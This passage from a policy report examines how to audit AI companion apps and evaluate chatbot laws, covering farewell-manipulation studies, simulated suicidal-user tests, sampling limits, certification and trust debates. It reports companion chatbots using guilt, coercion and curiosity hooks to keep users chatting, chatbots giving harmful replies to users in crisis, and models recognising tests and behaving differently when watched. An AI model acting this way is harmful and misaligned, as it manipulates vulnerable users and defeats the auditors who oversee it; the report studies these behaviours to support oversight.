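| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4 per cent. The researchers included Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it to behave differently. Its result suggests that a companion app can let people leave.

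Two authors classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly. But they had devised the categories after reading the replies, so their agreement shows that they applied the categories consistently, not that other people would call the same replies manipulative. The most common type, about a third of the total, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, something friends also say. About 13 per cent were harder to excuse, such as replies that described a character grabbing the user's arm.

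De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people in the chat. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its answer. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those whose companion said it had one more thing to tell them stayed for 98 seconds, and the other four tactics held people for 42 to 63 seconds. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

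The hint made people curious, while the other tactics mostly made them angry enough to write back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were still polite, and one assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

An extra minute is not much harm, and the participants were paid and had just started using the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a companion for months might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such replies. But because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that the replies caused people to stay, which is one of the things a regulator would have to prove under the EU's ban on manipulation.

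In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye from a fictional app. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it. The hint had neither effect, although it had kept people longest. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to remove the needy and coercive replies but not the hint, so outside testers need to look for the hint.

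In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a lecture on the same research, De Freitas (2026) added that curiosity did less to keep people chatting when they sensed an intention to manipulate them. This fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that a political chatbot was half as persuasive when people knew its purpose.

### Simulated users and automated graders

It would be unethical to test an app on suicidal teenagers, so testers simulate them. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for a Singaporean government agency, had a language model play six people, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow. Each persona appeared at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts and then with a plan. At each stage it had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for 960 conversations in all.

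Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. The table gives the share of conversations in which it flagged at least five instances.

| Chatbot, May to July 2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
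| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe reply. Grok recognised the danger in 85 per cent of conversations but still did badly. When the persona had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps offered a crisis referral in 5.4 per cent of cases and the general assistants in 82.9 per cent. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a protocol for such referrals, but the personas in this test were Singaporean.

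The test's weak point is its grader, GPT-5.4. Six outside reviewers assessed the definitions of risk and harm, and at least five of them accepted 22 of the 24, but they did not assess how GPT-5.4 applied the definitions. This matters most for the chatbots with the best scores. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 flagged at least one harmful instance in 46.7 per cent of conversations. Liao and colleagues treat these as isolated lapses, but some could be grading errors, and people would have to read the transcripts to find out.

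Grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 10 and 92.5 per cent. But the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5, at 12 and 20 conversations out of 120 each, could easily be due to chance.

Other tests also depend on automated grading. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with simulated users in 25 high-risk scenarios and used a language model to label the 1,674 exchanges.

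Signs of dependence may be harder to grade than a dangerous reply. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used three language models together to identify people in distress after a conflict with their companion. At least 83 per cent of the cases they flagged were real, but they missed between a third and just over half of the real cases, depending on the instructions. There were apparently only nine real cases, so these rates are rough. Still, a grader that misses so many would make an app look safer than it is.

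### What 1,000 clean conversations prove

An auditor who sees no failure in 1,000 independent conversations can rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. For any large number of tests with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

If a companion app has 10 million conversations a day, 1,000 clean tests are compatible with anything from no failures to 30,000 a day.

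| Clean test conversations | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible daily failures in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which is all of the app's traffic for three days. One failure in the first 1,000 conversations would raise the limit from 3 in 1,000 to about 4.7 in 1,000.

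Small tests are much better at catching common misconduct than at ruling out rare misconduct. Flourish showed no manipulation in 200 goodbyes. That result can't rule out a manipulation rate of 1.5 per cent, but it easily distinguishes Flourish from PolyBuzz, whose rate was 59 per cent. An occasional clingy goodbye may be tolerable, but encouraging suicide even once in 10,000 conversations is not, and a test of ordinary size can't exclude that rate.

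The limit also applies only to the kind of conversation tested. Suppose all 1,000 test users were suicidal, and one in every 1,000 real conversations involves a suicidal user. The app would have 10,000 such conversations a day, and the limit would allow 30 failures among them, not 30,000. If the auditor had tested a random mix of ordinary chats instead, only about one would have involved a suicidal user, and the auditor would have learned almost nothing about how the app treats such people. Auditors therefore learn more by concentrating on the situations where a failure would do the most harm.

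### Why the limit may not hold

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent, but simulated ones often aren't. If ten personas have 100 conversations each, the conversations with any one persona will resemble one another. Even a correlation of 0.1 between conversations with the same persona would make the 1,000 conversations only as informative as about 92 independent ones. The limit would then be more than 3 per cent, or over 300,000 failures a day.

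Real conversations are also longer than most tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 Character.AI users. The sessions averaged about 100 messages, whereas the farewell in the goodbye study came after four exchanges. A short test can miss failures that come later. For example, Brigham and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Grok's "Kids mode" produced sexual and violent content after prolonged use.

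Some harm may not appear in any single conversation. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 1,131 users, and those who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek a companion, so this doesn't prove that the app made anyone unhappy. If it did, the cause could be the combined effect of hundreds of pleasant conversations, each of which a grader would pass.

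A product can also change after the test. Georgiou and colleagues downloaded 25 apps in July 2026, and Google Play had updated seven of them by the time testing began on 28 July. Those updates had version numbers, but a company can replace the language model on its own servers without changing the app on the user's phone, and users may notice only that their companion has become colder.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that the most capable models are increasingly able to recognise tests, and notes that the evaluation group METR no longer considers pre-release testing sufficient. Companion tests can be easy to recognise, since a new account that sends scripted messages and then announces a crisis doesn't look like a typical customer. A company could also cheat, as Volkswagen did when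 it programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests.

More test conversations wouldn't solve these problems, but auditors can make their tests harder to spot by using older accounts and varied scripts. They can also compare the results with a sample of real conversations, with users' names removed. If Nora pleads in 1 per cent of test goodbyes and 20 per cent of real ones, the auditor knows that the test is wrong, even without knowing why.

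### Certification and who pays for it

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose to turn such tests into a certificate that buyers can understand. They argue that companies have little commercial reason to invest in safety if customers can't tell a careful product from one that merely advertises care. Their paper, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, compares ten existing schemes and finds that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

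The certificate would cover the whole deployed system, including the model. For Juniper, an assessor would examine Nora's instructions and memory, how the company monitors conversations, and what happens when a user complains. Certificates would come in tiers. The lowest would rely mainly on records that many responsible companies already keep, such as safety tests and incident reports. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. For example, an assessor might check whether Juniper's users are less lonely after six months, which tests of single conversations cannot show.

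The tiers follow LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, in which a building can make up for a weakness in one area with strengths in others. It would be dangerous if a companion app could make up for encouraging self-harm with good privacy practices, so the scheme's minimum standard on risk is essential.

The other model is SOC 2, a data security standard that became almost compulsory because business customers refused to buy from suppliers without it. Lonely people choosing a companion app are unlikely to be as strict. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that buyers may not care about certification, and want procurement rules, investors and insurers to press companies to get certified. App stores could do this more directly by requiring companion apps to have a certificate.

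The proposal says that evaluation should continue after release, but it doesn't specify what would trigger a renewal. An expiry date alone wouldn't be enough. If Juniper earned a certificate in March and the supplier of its language model replaced the model in April, the certificate would describe a product that no longer exists. A new model, a change to Nora's memory or personality, or a rise in serious complaints should each trigger a new test. The assessor could also repeat 200 goodbyes every month without warning. If Nora went from pleading in 1 per cent of goodbyes to 5 per cent, the expected number of pleading responses would rise from two to ten, which is enough to justify a closer look.

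The proposal also leaves open who would pay. It calls for assessors with no conflict of interest with the AI industry, public information about their methods, and checks on whether different assessors reach similar results. But companies pay for their own SOC 2 audits, and building owners pay for LEED certification. If Juniper could choose among several assessors, each would know that it might lose the customer by being strict.

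Other industries have had problems with evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Andersen approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from banks and gave top grades to risky mortgage securities those banks issued.

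These cases don't show how much of the failure the fees caused. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

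The same arrangement would suit companion apps. Companies could pay a levy into a fund, and a regulator could assign the assessors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. No company could then reward a lenient assessor. A regulator can have interests of its own, especially if it has promoted the scheme and would be embarrassed by failures. Publishing the test methods and letting outside researchers repeat the tests would help, as long as the exact scripts stayed secret until after the test.

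Connecticut may provide some early experience with audits. In June 2026 its governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations verify whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals.

### Audits alongside other evidence

Audits are useful even though they can't prove an app safe. With only 200 conversations per app, the goodbye study found a practice that millions of users might have encountered without knowing how common it was. Audits can also compare products under the same conditions, which lawsuits and individual complaints can't. Adam's Law in California will require independent audits, and companies' own risk assessments will be more credible if outsiders can repeat the tests.

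Other sources can show what audits miss. User complaints and hospital reports can reveal a harm too rare to appear in 1,000 conversations, although they don't show how common it is. A company's own logs can show how often something happens in real use, if an outsider checks how the company counted. Researchers can look for harm that builds up slowly by following the same people for months. Lawsuits can uncover what a company knew.

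A regulator could combine these sources by using what it learns from one to decide what to look for in the next. If several parents reported that Nora had told their children to keep secrets, an auditor could write 1,000 test conversations in which a child mentions a secret, and then search Juniper's logs for the same pattern. If the problem appeared in the logs but not in the tests, the regulator should rely on the logs.

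## How to find out whether a rule works

An audit can show that Nora, the persona in the Juniper example, pleads with users who say goodbye. To find out whether a law against such pleas works, researchers also need to know what Nora would have done without the law, and whether the change helped anyone.

### Four questions about a rule

Compliance, chatbot behavior, user wellbeing and privacy need separate measures, because a rule can succeed on one and fail on another. A company can comply with a rule without changing how its chatbot behaves, for example by publishing a suicide protocol that the chatbot doesn't follow. A chatbot can behave better without its users becoming any happier. Users who are doing well may still trust it with secrets that the company is free to sell.

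| Question | Usable measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies comply? | Share of apps that pass a check by outsiders with new accounts | Number of companies with a published protocol |
| Does the system behave differently? | Share of scripted goodbyes that get a plea, before and after the rule starts | Number of crisis referrals |
| Do users fare better? | Sleep, loneliness or self-harm in a sample of all teenagers | Time spent in one app |
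| Does users' trust match what the system deserves? | How often users follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong | Average trust in a survey |

California will publish the number of crisis referrals that companion chatbot companies make. Suppose a company reports 1,000 in one year and 2,000 in the next. If the number of users in crisis rose from 2,000 to 4,000, the chatbot missed half of them in both years. If it stayed at 2,000, the chatbot has stopped missing anyone. The chatbot may also have started giving the helpline number to users who aren't in crisis, such as someone who says an exam is killing them. An outsider could tell these cases apart by reading a sample of conversations, including some that the company's filter didn't flag, and counting how many users in crisis got a referral.

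Average trust is misleading in a different way. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 health questions correctly and 20 wrongly. Before a new rule, users follow 90 per cent of the right answers and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. Afterwards they follow 88 per cent and 40 per cent. The number of wrong answers they follow falls from 17 to 8, while the number of right ones falls only from 72 to about 70. But because users now follow about 78 answers in total instead of 89, a survey would probably show that trust had fallen, and a government that wanted people to trust AI more might call the rule a failure.

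Surveys of trust also depend on what people say about themselves. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, which researchers can observe, for example by recording whether someone looks up a chatbot's answer elsewhere.

If a survey asks users of an AI companion "Do you trust Nora?", there may be no correct answer to check theirs against. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, describes a common analysis in which someone is trustworthy for a particular person with regard to a particular thing. The survey question doesn't name the thing. A better question would be whether the company may sell users' chats, because their answers could be compared with the company's terms.

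### Using the states' different start dates

Differences between state chatbot laws allow a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in a state with a new law to the change over the same period in a state without one. New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's new duties follow in July. Virginia has no such law. Its legislature sent two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study, which resulted in *AI Chatbots* (2026).

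Suppose researchers ask teenagers in both states whether a chatbot kept them up late in the past week. All the figures here are invented.

| | December 2026 | June 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Virginia | 18% | 16% | −2 points |

Late nights fell by 5 points in New York, but they also fell by 2 points in Virginia, perhaps because of the season or because teenagers were getting bored with chatbots. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between these changes, (15 − 20) − (16 − 18) = −3 points.

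The two states can start at different levels. The method assumes only that New York would have changed as much as Virginia without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two states changed by similar amounts between earlier surveys.

They would also need a lot of teenagers. With 2,000 in each state at each date, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 0.3, so the law might have had no effect. With 5,000, it would run from a fall of 5.1 points to a fall of 0.9.

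Even then, something else might have happened only in New York, such as a new rule on phones in schools. The staggered dates help researchers check for this. If late nights drop in New York after January and in California after July, coincidence is a less likely explanation, and each further state adds another test. But the laws differ, so a drop in both states wouldn't show which provision caused it.

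They should also avoid using New York as the comparison for California. Suppose California's law cuts late nights by 3 points in the second half of 2027, while the effect of New York's law grows by another 3 points as companies get better at complying. The difference between the two changes would be zero, so California's law would seem to have had no effect. A state that still has no law is a safer comparison.

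### What would spoil the comparison

Companies often change a product for the whole country. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors throughout the United States, and JCOTS lists voluntary safeguards for minors at OpenAI, Google and Meta. If companies responded to New York's law by changing their chatbots nationwide, late nights might fall by 5 points in Virginia too. The estimated effect would then be zero, even though the law had helped teenagers in both states. Testing the same apps from both states every month would reveal this, because the chatbots would change in both at about the same time.

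Users can also move to apps that ignore the law. Suppose researchers follow one app with 1,000 teenage users, 200 of whom lose sleep because of it. After the law starts, 60 of those 200 switch to an unregulated app and stay up just as late. The researchers now find 140 teenagers losing sleep among the app's 940 remaining users, so the rate has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent even though nobody is sleeping better. The survey should therefore sample from all teenagers, not only from one app's users.

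The worst outcomes are too rare for this method. Suppose a state has 500,000 teenage users, and 50 of them die by suicide each year. A law that prevented one death in ten would save five lives a year, but the annual number of deaths would vary by about seven by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need data on about 1,500 deaths before the law and nearly as many after it, or roughly 30 years of data on each side. Researchers would do better to measure something more common, such as hospital visits for self-harm, and to investigate each death individually.

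### What companies' records would add

Outsiders can test an app, but only the company knows what the app says to real users. Three kinds of company records would make the New York study much stronger. Monthly counts by state would show how often chatbots answered real goodbyes with a plea to stay. A dated list of model changes would help researchers separate the effect of the law from the effects of updates. A sample of conversations would let them check the company's counts.

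The sample of conversations is the hardest to justify, since people confide in AI companions because they expect privacy. Researchers could instead write the counting software and have the company run it, so that only totals leave its servers. An auditor would still have to read a few conversations, with names removed, to check that the software identified pleas correctly.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms, but most companion apps are too small to be covered. California's annual reports will give researchers the number of referrals but not the number of crises.

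### A field test of age checks

Researchers can learn a good deal without help from companies. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) tested whether pornographic websites check ages in Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which all require it. The researchers merged lists of the 100 most visited adult sites in each country and removed dating sites and others that didn't fit, which left 154.

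They then visited all 154 sites from each country, using a service that routes traffic through a local connection. To check whether sites treated such visitors differently, they repeated the Italian visits from an ordinary Italian connection and saw no difference. Two researchers recorded on a shared form whether each site checked ages, how, and through which company, and a third settled disagreements.

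| Visited from | Sites with an age check | Share of 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 69 | 45% |
| France | 38 | 25% |
| Germany | 7 | 5% |
| Italy | 4 | 3% |

The sites were the same in every row, so the gaps can't come from one country having more careful websites. A site that checks the ages of British visitors but not Italian ones is able to check ages and has chosen not to do so in Italy. The study can't show whether the wording of the laws, the threat of enforcement or the time since the laws took effect explains that choice.

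Lavermicocca and colleagues also tested the checks by completing each one honestly to confirm that it functioned, then trying to get past it. The most common check estimates a visitor's age from a selfie, and no company's version withstood every test. So a regulator who counted sites with a check would have overestimated how well the law protected children, even in Britain.

The tests don't show how many children get through, because the researchers were security experts with skills most 12-year-olds lack. The paper acknowledges that a weak check may still stop a child who lands on a site by accident. But adults who submit a selfie or an ID take the same privacy risk whether or not the check works.

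The same design would suit companion apps. Testers could open each app from New York, California and Virginia, say that they are 15, and record the notices, the age check and how the app replies when they say goodbye. They would need to start before New York's law takes effect, which is less than four weeks away as of early December 2026.

### Virginia's advice to build in a review

JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but recommended legislation anyway because some users had suffered severely. It drew on the history of social media, where companies didn't share their data, independent research was slow, and legislators waited for answers they didn't get.

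The study therefore advises Virginia to build data collection and review into the law. Companies would have to file risk assessments and report harmful incidents, user complaints and crisis referrals, including the circumstances of those referrals. After one year, JCOTS would report on how good this information was and what the state had learned from it, and recommend improvements. The study also recommends that the state's behavioural health department collect data from local services on mental health crises linked to digital products. These data would be especially valuable because they wouldn't depend on what companies choose to notice.

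One year is long enough to find out whether companies are filing useless reports, but probably too short to find out whether teenagers are better off. The proposal also doesn't include a measurement from before the law takes effect, so reviewers couldn't tell whether the law had changed anything for Virginia's teenagers.

Virginia could go further and require companies to introduce some safeguards for a random half of users first, though it would be wrong to do this with a suicide protocol. JCOTS's suggested break reminders every two hours could be tested this way, since nobody has published a trial of mandated reminders. Delaying reminders by a month for half the users would do those users little harm and would give clearer evidence of whether reminders work than any comparison between states.

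### Games between users, developers and regulators

Such studies take years. Meanwhile, game theory can show the conditions a rule needs to work, though not whether those conditions hold. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models three groups of players. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce the rules or cut corners. Following the main idea of evolutionary game theory, players copy others in their own group who are doing better instead of calculating the best move.

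In the paper's main example, a user gains 4 points from a safe system, nothing from refusing, and less than 4, possibly a loss, from an unsafe system. A developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, spends 0.5 to make the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator catches it making an unsafe one. A regulator also earns 4 when a user adopts a system, as if a tax on AI funded it, and spends 0.5 to enforce the rules and another 0.5 to punish an offender.

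In this version, enforcement collapses. A regulator gets its 4 points whether or not it does its job, so those that neglect it do better and the others copy them. Developers then stop paying for safety. Higher fines make no difference because nobody imposes them. Users adopt the unsafe systems if they still benefit from them, and otherwise refuse to use AI.

One of the two remedies Alalawi and colleagues tried was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This can produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers behave, regulators stop looking because they have nobody left to catch, and unsafe systems return.

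The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator then loses its 4 points. Once developers comply, a regulator that enforces the rules earns 4 points minus 0.5 for enforcement, or 3.5, while one that doesn't earns nothing. But if enforcement takes 5 points, the regulator that enforces the rules loses a point and would do better to stop. Users keep trusting and developers keep complying only while regulators gain more from public confidence than they lose by enforcing the rules.

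For developers, safety is worthwhile when the fine, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. With a fine of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, the product of the two shares must exceed one third. That requires more than a third of users to adopt if every regulator enforces, and more than two thirds if only half of regulators do.

The model's weak point is that it ties the regulator's income to whether people use AI. New York's attorney general keeps her budget even if teenagers stop using chatbots, so users' distrust may put little pressure on her, although voters' distrust might put more. The model also assumes that everyone knows which regulators are diligent.

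*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) addresses that assumption by adding journalists and other commentators, who can either pay to investigate or simply guess. It finds that the media can partly substitute for regulators if good investigation is affordable and rewarded. In one such case in China, reporters' tests led a local regulator to have the app EchoMe withdrawn for corrections.

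*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) replaced the simple players with language models. GPT-4o or Mistral Large played all three roles, and both were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts. In single-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's reputation led GPT-4o's players to trust and comply more, but led Mistral's players to refuse AI and break the rules, even when enforcement took few resources. Because the results depend on which model plays, the game is poor evidence about people. Both models are also now old, and they may have reproduced attitudes to regulation from their training data.

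Bashir and colleagues returned to simple players but let users and developers meet repeatedly. Their model can settle into any of three states: users refuse unsafe AI, users widely adopt unsafe AI, or users widely adopt safe AI. Wide adoption of safe AI requires that penalties exceed the cost of safety and that checks be cheap enough for users to do occasionally.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a developer earns 4 points a round, safety costs 1 and the penalty for being unsafe is only 0.5. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 a round and a safe one earns 3. If users check and leave after the first of ten rounds, the unsafe developer averages only 0.35 a round. But once every developer is safe, users gain nothing by checking, so they stop, and being unsafe earns more again unless the penalty exceeds 1. None of these models contains data on real regulators,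 but this one gives legislators a reason to publish audit results that users can read in a minute.

### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

A rule can also achieve the wrong goal. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) makes this criticism of the EU. The European Commission wanted trustworthy AI because it thought distrust was holding back the technology's use. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act tried to make AI trustworthy by requiring that high-risk systems be assessed before sale and that their remaining risks be "acceptable". In many cases the provider would make the assessment itself.

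Laux and colleagues object that a system doesn't deserve the public's trust just because experts find its risk acceptable. Deciding what is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and the proposal left much of that judgement to companies that want to sell the product. Trustworthiness also has to be maintained through continuing controls, communication and accountability, so a label awarded before sale can't establish it. The strategy may also be circular, because people who don't trust the institutions behind the label have little reason to trust the label. Their review covers AI in public services, where citizens often can't opt out. None of the experiments and surveys they reviewed had studied EU citizens.

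Bareis makes the related complaint that the EU's framework never defines trust and so comes close to calling AI trustworthy because the EU regulates it. *Beyond trustworthy AI* adds that the final Act still sets no explicit goal for human trust.

Few people can test an AI system themselves, just as few can test a lift, so they need someone to do it for them. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the Act's risk classes and its CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, as stand-ins for trustworthiness that work because regulators oversee them. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. Regulators have to make a yes-or-no decision, because a product is either on the market or not.

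But that decision is about whether to allow a product. A regulator can reasonably allow a companion app that no lonely person should rely on, just as it allows alcohol. Nora would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, so she could go on sale with a notice that she is an AI but without any assessment of how she affects her users.

Laux and colleagues want continuing checks, and The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that they also recommend giving the public more say. But more human involvement isn't always better, and human overseers need to be checked too. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) cites research in which overseers were unreliable because they lacked competence or had bad incentives.

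### Whether systems should trust their users

Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that regulators have overlooked that AI systems also treat people as more or less reliable, by giving weight to some inputs and discounting others. Maggetti claims only that this works like trust and has similar consequences, not that the systems feel anything. Like a person, a system can then trust someone who doesn't deserve it or distrust someone who does.

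A system that always obeys people will obey careless or malicious ones too. A system that can override people might prevent a disaster or cause one, and nobody can fully predict when it will refuse. Maggetti proposes "watchful trust" in both directions, with limited autonomy for the machine and continued oversight by people.

Critics can object to using words like "trust" and "distrust" for AI systems. Bareis quotes the philosopher Karen Jones, who holds that one can trust only things that have wills, and presumably a thing without a will can't trust anything either. A thermostat that ignores a faulty sensor doesn't distrust it in any interesting sense. Talk of distrust could also do harm if it led a court to ask whether Nora was right to distrust a user instead of whether the company designed her well.

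When 15-year-old Maya tells Nora that she is 20, lawmakers have to decide whether the app may accept her answer. When a user says that he was joking about suicide, the app has to accept or reject that claim, and China's rules may then require the provider to contact somebody against his wishes. Researchers can measure both kinds of mistake in age checks: the share of children whom the app accepts as adults and the share of adults whom it treats as children. If a law counts only one kind, it will push companies towards making more of the other.

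### Whether any evidence could support a guarantee

None of these methods can guarantee that a rule will work in future conversations, because they all draw on a finite number of conversations, people and years. A test that finds no failures can't rule out rare ones. Similarly, a study of a law such as the New York survey would describe only the apps of June 2027 and the teenagers who used them then.

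Compliance with some rules can be nearly guaranteed, because they don't depend on what a language model says. If a law requires an exit button that closes the chat, a few lines of ordinary code can do it, and an inspector can read them or even prove that they work. The same is true of a one-hour limit on sessions or a ban on push notifications. The proof covers only the code the inspector saw, so someone must still check that the company is running it. Compliance with a ban on pleading with users to stay can't be proved this way, because nobody can define every possible plea precisely enough.

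No proof could show that Maya sleeps better or trusts Nora only as far as she should, because both depend on Maya as well as on the code. A company can still promise to pay if she comes to harm, but that guarantee depends on the company's ability to pay.

A regulator can honestly publish only dated, limited claims about anything that depends on the model's words. It might report that testers posing as minors said goodbye to Nora 300 times in June 2027 and never got a plea to stay, so the true rate of pleas in such conversations was probably below 1 per cent. The report would also say that the finding lapses when the company changes the model.
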